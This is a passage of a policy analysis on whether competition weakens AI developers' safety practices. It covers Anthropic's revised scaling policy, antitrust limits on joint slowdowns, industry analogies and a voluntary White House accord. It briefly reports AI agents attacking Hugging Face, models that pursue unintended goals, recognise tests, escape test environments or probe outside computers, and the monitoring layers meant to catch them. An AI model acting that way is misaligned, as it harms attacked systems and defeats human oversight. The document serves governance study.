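The best-documented case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards.

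Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version relies on regular risk reports, a published list of safety goals and reviews by outsiders. The institute's experts found that it replaced Anthropic's promise to pause on its own with a commitment only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

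Anthropic gave rivalry as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

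Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about how much it gave up when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change and takes significant responsibility for it, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers consider the commitment broken, and that some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

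If the defenders are right that the promise was always conditional, it was weaker than it looked from the start, and the 2026 change mattered less. But then rivalry would have limited the promise since 2023. Either way, a developer founded on concern about safety, with the best safety grade in the industry, decided that it could not commit to stopping alone.

A company's own explanation is still weak evidence of why it acted. Blaming competitors sounds better than admitting to wanting revenue, and Anthropic may have had both motives. There is no similar developer without rivals to compare it with. The four companies that weakened their pledges also faced the same investors, customers and lack of binding rules in the United States, any of which could have contributed.

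Gan's model gives some support to Anthropic's reasoning, because in it one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter as much as a common rule. But a quarter of a large reduction is still worth having, so the model does not show that a lone pause would be pointless. The model also leaves out how a broken promise affects trust. One of the institute's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined other companies' frameworks as well, although the timing alone cannot show that one company followed another.

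### Late tests and late documents

A developer in a hurry can also keep its rules but carry them out late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had been using it broadly for a period. Testing in that order protects the public but not the company's own systems, where a model that pursues unintended goals would first have a chance to cause trouble. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

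Google was significantly late publishing the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Meta never issued a technical report for Llama 4. A rush to release could explain both cases, but so could neglect or a wish for secrecy.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder. They kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, and 55 were entirely new, so the drop is not strong evidence that developers share less as competition grows. Some of the decline is real, because companies withdrew information they had once published. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training, though it remained one of the most open companies. This suggests that the pressure towards secrecy is not confined to the leaders.

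### Holding back while competing

Rivalry does not always push developers to release a model that customers want. Anthropic withheld Mythos, which had found thousands of security flaws across almost every major operating system and web browser, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mythos could also write programs to exploit them for as little as $50 a run. Criminals and many legitimate security firms would have paid for these abilities.

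OpenAI similarly restricted a cybersecurity model to customers it had vetted in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). In the same week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely used capability ranking. OpenAI therefore limited sales of a valuable product while two rivals were competing for first place.

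Other restrictions that year came from the government. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, in June, and within days the U.S. Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. We can learn little from these cases about how developers behave when left alone, but they show that a government can slow a release by a leading developer without reducing the number of competitors.

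Restricting a product is also much easier than slowing research. OpenAI can still charge vetted customers, and a developer that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one. In Gan's model, the danger depends on the pace of capability research, which a restricted release does not change. Withholding Mythos reduced the risk of misuse but may have lengthened Anthropic's lead. The training delay Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus is stronger evidence of restraint, because it slowed the company's progress.

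Both companies have also said they would support a wider slowdown, but only if their main competitors in several countries stopped too. Together with the change to Anthropic's policy, these cases suggest that developers will accept limited losses to prevent a specific, visible danger, but will not promise in advance to fall behind.

OpenAI has also brought in outside evaluators of the kind Fudenberg and Koh suggest, though Zvi describes them in *AI #195* as only "somewhat embedded".

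### Do customers reward safety?

The best sign that business customers care about safety comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and colleagues, Stanford CRFM, 2025). Four of the companies it scored sell mainly to businesses: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. On average, they earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models. A bank that has to answer to its own regulator may well ask an AI supplier where its training data came from.

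Some of the gap may reflect the effort companies put into writing their own reports for the index, rather than what their customers demanded. All four of these companies wrote their own reports, but only three of the other nine did. One company refused to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure that offsets competitive pressure. This effort has had limited success so far. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose, four developers' grades fell and three stayed the same. Participation in the transparency index dropped from 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Wan and colleagues observed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. They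 suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects.

Anthropic has the best safety grade and has grown extremely fast. This may be because customers value safety, but its models are also among the most capable, so its growth may have nothing to do with its grade. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, when it also gave up its promise to pause, so any revenue lost from customers who objected was too small to show in the total.

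AI companies disclose less about usage than about most other subjects, so it is hard to tell whether customers leave a developer after an accident. Better information might make customers more demanding. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, argues that a company planning to run an open-weight model on its own computers wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default. He hopes that the results published in his tracker will start a "race to the top", but the tracker is too new to show whether buyers will use it.

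The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it lost the contract. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up revenue on principle while its rivals were ready to take the work. xAI, for example, has committed to military use of its systems "without ideological constraints". Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their earlier bans on military use.

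## How competition has affected safety in other industries

Researchers cannot use AI developers' records to separate the effect of competition from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Some older industries offer better evidence, because competition grew more in some places or lines of business than in others, and researchers could compare the results. Competition made some of these industries safer and others more lenient, depending largely on what customers wanted and what they could see.

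### Hospitals and software

In 2006 England's National Health Service (NHS) began to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. Before then, local public agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors referred patients to the facilities available, according to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Under the new system, the government set the price of each treatment, and hospitals received that price for each patient they treated. Hospitals could no longer compete on price, so they had to attract patients through quality.

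Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Because the reform covered the whole country at once, there were no unaffected hospitals to compare them with. The researchers instead compared city hospitals that had several neighbours with remote ones, which faced less competition. If the death rate had fallen by two percentage points in the cities and one point elsewhere, for instance, they would have attributed the one-point difference to competition.

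The researchers measured hospital concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), based on where each neighbourhood's residents went for treatment. A good hospital draws patients away from its rivals, which makes its market look more concentrated. To avoid this bias, the researchers used patient flows predicted from factors such as distance instead of actual flows. They concluded that competition saved lives without raising costs.

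According to a software-generated summary of an early version of the paper by Gaynor and colleagues, a 10-point rise in the concentration index, presumably on a scale from 0 to 100, is associated with a 2.46 percent higher death rate after heart attacks. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise die, that means two or three more deaths. The figure is only a rough guide, because the software may have misread the paper's results. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), a separate study of the same reform, also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

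Critics pointed out that heart attack patients do not choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to the nearest one. Allyson Pollock and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2011 that the studies therefore had not shown that patient choice saved lives. Gaynor and colleagues treat heart attack deaths as a marker of how well a hospital is run. That is reasonable, since a manager who fears losing other patients may improve the whole hospital, but it means they measured the effect of competition on patients the hospitals were not competing for. Only 45 percent of patients in a government survey remembered being offered a choice.

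An earlier NHS reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts at negotiated prices, and the public bodies that bought their services could see waiting times much more easily than death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that waiting times fell in competitive areas but heart attack deaths rose. The hospitals apparently cut waiting times at the expense of aspects of care that buyers could not easily see. In *Are healthcare market reforms delivering better outcomes for patients?*, Propper now favours more help for patients who find it hard to choose, along with stronger regulation to keep these markets open.

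Software companies also compete on security, which customers notice at least once a flaw becomes public. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies released a repair, or patch, when different numbers of other companies had the same flaw. The results suggest that companies released patches faster when more direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when more companies in other markets did. One plausible reason for the second effect is that the first company to publish a patch draws attention to the flaw, which leaves the others' customers exposed.

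Patching flaws quickly is only part of security. A company that rushes out a product with many flaws and patches them quickly would score well on this measure, although its customers might have been safer with a later release.

The finding does not hold for all software either. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) studied about ten years of patches for web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. Browser makers patched security flaws faster when the market was more concentrated, though the advantage shrank when one company became too dominant.

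### Garages and rating agencies

In New York State, private garages run the emissions tests that cars must pass. Drivers choose the garage, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. Many drivers want a lenient garage because they have to pay for repairs if their car fails, and a garage that passes them may win years of profitable repair work.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead (0.07 / 7). The first competitor had roughly three times this effect. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following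 year, so stations lost repeat business by failing cars.

Areas with many testing stations might simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should have little or no effect. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

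The most useful comparison for regulation is between cars that faced looser and stricter versions of the test. A mechanic can clear a car's fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made the newer cars harder to pass dishonestly. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and barely changed that of the newer ones. The same kinds of garage faced the same kinds of rival in both cases, so making the test harder to cheat seems to have removed most of the harm from competition.

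With no competitor nearby, new stations had a pass rate 0.96 points lower than established ones. But their pass rate rose by about 0.29 points with each additional competitor, four times as fast as at established stations, so new stations became the more lenient group once they had about five competitors nearby (0.96 / 0.22 ≈ 4.4, where 0.22 is the difference between the two groups' increases per competitor).

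Credit ratings create a similar conflict. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the company being rated normally pays for it and wants a high one, because that lets it borrow more cheaply.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival to the two older ones. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

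They also became worse at predicting trouble. Companies with ratings below investment grade, the level many pension funds and other investors require, ought to default much more often than companies above it. Becker and Milbourn estimated the difference over three years:

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Default rate below investment grade compared with above it |
|---|---|
| 13% (low competition) | 7.7 times as high |
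| Median | 4.7 times as high |
| 31% (high competition) | 2.2 times as high |

Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $5 million by overrating a client, with a 10 percent chance that investors find out and the agency loses its future profits. If those profits are worth $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new competitor reduces those profits to $40 million, the expected loss is only $4 million, and the agency gains by overrating the client.

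This evidence is weaker than the evidence on garages. The test of how well ratings predicted default uses fewer than 200 defaults, and Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that differed in some other way. Becker and Milbourn tried several methods to rule this out, but *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. If that finding is right, competition did not inflate ratings, though that alone would not explain why the ratings predicted default less well.

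The effect of competition may also depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS did. DBRS, a smaller agency, seemed to use leniency to win business, and S&P and Moody's may have been stricter than DBRS to protect their reputations. Regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

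### Banks

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks more or less likely to fail. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) makes the best-known case against competition. A government guarantee protects depositors, so they have little reason to avoid a reckless bank. The bank's owners still have a reason to be careful, because if it fails they lose its licence and the future profits that come with it. Competition reduces those profits, so the owners have less to lose.

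Keeley studied large American banking groups from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, when new laws and rivals were eroding their protected markets. He used the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets as a sign of its market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer.

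John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) challenged this reasoning in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. In their model, borrowers choose how much risk to take. A bank with few competitors charges higher interest on loans, which leads its borrowers to take more risk.

Suppose a business borrows $100. It can choose a safe project that returns $130, or a risky one that returns $135 with 80 percent probability and nothing otherwise. If it has to repay $105, the safe project earns it $25 and the risky one an average of $24 (0.8 × $30), so it chooses the safe project. If it has to repay $115, the safe project earns it $15 and the risky one an average of $16, so it chooses the risky project, and the bank has a 20 percent chance of losing its money. In this example, competition that lowers interest rates on loans makes the bank safer.

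Both effects can operate together. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) pointed out that lower interest rates also shrink the income from borrowers who repay, which a bank needs to cover its losses on those who don't. In their model, adding competitors to a concentrated market usually makes banks safer at first, but riskier beyond some point.

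### Four questions

The hospitals and the garages both had fixed prices, so they competed on what their customers considered quality, which was survival for patients and a passing result for drivers. Four factors explain most of the differences between industries: whether buyers can tell how safe a product is, whether they want it to be safe, who is harmed when it isn't, and whether a regulator sets a minimum standard.

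| Market | Can the buyer see safety? | Does the buyer want it? | Who is harmed? | Is there a floor? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | The patient | Government monitoring | Fewer deaths, though critics dispute the cause |
| Software with known flaws | Partly | Yes | Mainly the user | Little | Faster patches, but not for browsers |
| Emissions tests | Yes | Often not | People who breathe the air | Yes, but weak for older cars | More lenient tests |
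| Credit ratings | Partly | Often not | Investors | Weak | Less reliable ratings, disputed |
| Banks | Poorly | Insured depositors have little reason to | The insurer and taxpayers | Rules on capital | Disputed |

The 1990s hospital reform helps answer the first question. The buyers presumably wanted fewer deaths as much as patients did ten years later, but they could not easily see how many patients died, and competition seems to have made care worse. The newer cars in New York help answer the last question, because a stricter minimum standard nearly eliminated the effect of competition even though drivers still wanted their cars to pass.

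The questions fit other cases less well. Browser users want security and suffer when they don't have it, yet browser makers patched faster in a more concentrated market. Perhaps few users know how quickly their browser gets a patch, but that explanation is a guess made after seeing the result. In banking, the questions cover Keeley's argument but leave out the borrowers, whose behaviour drives the result in Boyd and De Nicoló's model. The questions also come from the same few industries they are supposed to explain, so they are an untested guide to where problems might arise.

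### A reliable assistant and a model that refuses less

A business choosing an AI assistant to answer its customers is in much the same position as a hospital patient, but it has better information because it can test two models on 1,000 old enquiries and count the mistakes. It wants fewer mistakes because, like the businesses in Tsoy's model, it bears much of their cost. Competition should therefore make assistants more reliable for this kind of buyer.

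The 1990s hospitals suggest that competition could make AI less safe if businesses compare only price and speed, because a developer can then win a contract by spending less on checking answers. Competition may also do less for safety when mistakes harm someone other than the buyer, such as job applicants whom an employer's model wrongly rejects.

A user who wants fewer refusals is like a driver looking for a lenient garage. He sees a refusal immediately and can try another model within minutes. Most such users have harmless purposes, and competition serves them well if it leads developers to build filters that better distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. But a developer can also reduce refusals by loosening its filter. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests, of which 990 are harmless and 10 would help someone commit a serious crime. If the developer halves its refusals without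 improving the filter, the model will answer 495 of the harmless requests and 5 of the dangerous ones. The developer gains from answering both kinds, and other people bear most of the harm.

The pressure to relax safety standards may in one respect be stronger on AI developers than it was on garages. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of test stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, whereas a developer that loosens its filter often breaks only its own policy. On the other hand, a famous developer has more to lose from a scandal than a small garage, and journalists can test its model themselves. The evidence from New York suggests that a new developer won't necessarily be careless, but may become so when it has to win customers in a crowded market. A required test that is hard to cheat could matter more than the number of developers.

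### A developer choosing its evaluator

An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator is in the same position as a company that pays for a credit rating. The developer usually wants a favourable report, while the people who rely on the report neither choose nor pay the evaluator. Competition among evaluators could therefore lower their standards, even if it also made their tests cheaper and faster.

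A developer could also consult several evaluators and publish only the best result, which would raise its chance of getting a clean report even if every evaluator were honest. If each evaluator has an independent 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one clean report is 66 percent with three evaluators (1 − 0.7³) and 83 percent with five.

Becker and Milbourn explain why companies can't easily avoid having their ordinary bonds rated. S&P and Moody's rate almost every bond that American companies sell to the public, whether or not the companies pay, and can use their published accounts to do so. For more complicated financial products, the issuer can prevent a rating by withholding information. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary bonds, since anyone with enough computing power can test them without permission. A developer that keeps its model's weights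 private has more control over who examines the model and how deeply. Outsiders can still do some testing without the developer's invitation if the model is available to the public, but not if the developer uses it only internally.

Slow feedback makes the problem worse. A bond may not come due for ten or twenty years, so investors can take a long time to discover that its rating was too generous. If an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe from misuse, the mistake might not be discovered for years either, and if no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was right or lucky.

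Changing who pays could help. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations. Rating agencies also charged investors until the early 1970s, when they switched to charging issuers, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy to share a rating without paying for it. AI test results are even easier to copy, so evaluators may struggle to fund themselves by charging readers.

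A second evaluator doesn't necessarily make testing worse. Becker and Milbourn also mention a study which found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had served. How examiners are chosen and paid may matter more than how many there are. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, because it made them together, but AI developers could copy the whole arrangement.

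### Harms without precedent

Frontier AI differs from all these industries because a new developer may speed up the arrival of models with abilities that nobody has yet learned to control. A new hospital does not make diseases more dangerous, and a new garage does not make car exhaust more harmful. The studies of other industries measure how carefully firms handle a familiar danger, so they provide little evidence about how quickly competition creates new ones.

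Minimum safety standards are also easier to set for familiar dangers. New York could decide which cars should fail emissions tests because scientists had already linked exhaust to lung disease and other illnesses. A regulator that wants to prevent loss of control over AI must choose a limit before anyone has seen the harm, and may have to rely on tests that a model can recognise as tests. If the limit is wrong, developers can all comply and still be unsafe.

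Reputation gives firms a reason to be careful only if people can learn from a failure and punish the firm responsible. Investors who lose money on a bond can distrust the next rating from the agency that rated it. After an AI catastrophe on the largest scale, people might have no later chance to punish the developer or choose a safer one.

Researchers who try to measure whether competition makes such a catastrophe more likely will have too few cases to learn from, as customers do when they compare two models. Bennett and colleagues had 28 million tests, and even Becker and Milbourn had more than 100 defaults to compare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year with five developers and 2 percent with ten. The chance of getting through 20 years without one is then 82 percent with five developers (0.99²⁰) and 67 percent with ten (0.98²⁰). Twenty years without a catastrophe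 would therefore be likely even if the extra developers had doubled the danger.

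## Joint safety agreements, safety rules and antitrust law

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would support a wider slowdown if their main competitors joined it, but they cannot simply agree to one. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to give their customers less, and a joint slowdown would do that even if it also made a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose four developers agree to hold back their next models for three months. If 100 million subscribers would each have valued the better model at $5 a month, the delay costs them $1.5 billion. If it also lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point, it saves society an expected $5 billion, so the agreement would do more good than harm. But American courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and most of the people this one protects are not customers, so courts have no settled way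 to count the $5 billion.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, however good the motive. They judge most others case by case, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better or cheaper product. Customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

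A developer may legally slow down alone, even if it hopes that its rivals will notice and do the same, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain each other in this way, by watching and responding. Real developers would find this harder, since they cannot see most of a rival's progress, and asking about it creates a legal risk.

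An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court answered that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make an exception. Joint safety work can still be legal, because courts count product improvements from cooperation as a benefit.

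Sharing safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. If one developer discovers a way around its model's safeguards and warns the others, each can fix its own model without any agreement to limit sales. The warning becomes riskier if it includes business plans. For example, if a developer warns its rivals that the model it will release in March can break into most web browsers, they also learn what it can build and when it will launch.

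Common standards are usually legal too, but competitors can abuse them. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the companies in 1988. An AI standard could shut out newcomers in the same way, for instance by requiring a test that only the largest developers can run. Developers could also use a standard to conceal an agreement to slow down. Agreeing that testing must last 90 days is agreeing to a delay, whereas agreeing on what a model must pass before release still lets each developer work as fast as it likes.

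Among safety agreements, those on the pace of development or release dates most resemble agreements to limit output. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, talks about training investment, model capabilities and release timing all come close to violating antitrust law. Because few earlier cases resemble a joint slowdown, a court might weigh its benefits instead of condemning it automatically, but the engineers' case would make it hard to defend.

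Joint safety agreements can also make products less safe, because companies could use them to agree to develop safety improvements slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed. Under antitrust law, such a request is one of the safest things competitors can do together, because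 American courts generally protect companies that lobby jointly, even for a law that would hurt their rivals.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work.

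His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could support the second and third steps by checking whether companies were keeping their word.

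Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging". He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that companies should set standards together without waiting for legislation, because legislation takes time and AI is advancing quickly.

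OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk all expressed support the same day, but they may not have meant the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse without slowing research, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos. It would also keep the better product from customers, which is the part of a slowdown that matters most under antitrust law.

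AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. That is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His suspicion makes sense because regulation can make it expensive to enter a market, and an exemption lets the companies already there stop competing with one another.

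In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial rivalry could cause a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that binds everyone equally would help preserve its lead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

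On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the executives reached an agreement in public when they endorsed Amodei's essay, and they cite the July letter as evidence that the agreement began to form earlier. They claim that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable.

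The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. They do not object to a developer that slows down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for rules.

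The plaintiffs' factual case looks weaker than their legal argument. Three executives said they agreed with an essay, but that does not necessarily mean they agreed to do anything. The essay itself left limits on pace for the companies to work out later, in part with government support. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes news and commentary. That record does not suggest Google had promised to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate the monetary value of progress that did not happen.

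Even a weak case can discourage cooperation when the possible damages are large. If a court found that 50 million subscribers had each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $600 million, and the developers would owe triple that, $1.8 billion. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to stay out of safety talks even when they are legal.

### What existing guidance covers

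Several current and former antitrust officials think that developers can cooperate on safety under current law. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, is quoted in Mondaq as saying that AI companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, says that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, the Antitrust Division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

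Woodward suggested a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. In it, the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about attacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if they did it properly. For example, companies could exchange the signature of a malicious program or a method of blocking it. The agencies distinguished this from sharing information about prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

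Similar guidance for AI could cover reports of a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, signs that a model is cheating in tests, or an agent that escaped its test environment. The 2014 statement offers little help to developers that want to jointly postpone their next training runs, because that is a decision about strategy and output.

A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, for example, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a programme for exchanging cybersecurity information in the energy industry. AI developers could request a similar letter about a shared database of dangerous incidents.

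Neither kind of guidance gives immunity. Each describes only how an agency intends to use its own powers, and the agency can change its position. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the agency's view persuasive. Only Congress can create a new exemption. In 2015 it exempted companies that exchange information about cybersecurity threats and defences, but still prohibited them from fixing prices or exchanging plans for future competition.

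Khan and Kanter are therefore largely right about sharing findings, but their argument does not address the developers' main concern, which is that a rival will overtake them if they spend three more months on testing. Unlike a faulty safeguard, that is a problem no developer can fix alone. Laws against defective products help when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but no company could pay for the largest disasters. If developers do need to slow down for testing, they will need either an antitrust exemption from Congress or a law that makes all of them slow down.

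### What the companies promised at the White House

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta. The accord is voluntary and created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

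- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

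For instance, if a model begins to probe outside computers during training, the monitoring should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team or the outside auditor should find out why, and the directors should make sure someone fixes the monitoring.

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing. This is the weak point, because each company can look for a lenient auditor, as companies may do with credit rating agencies.

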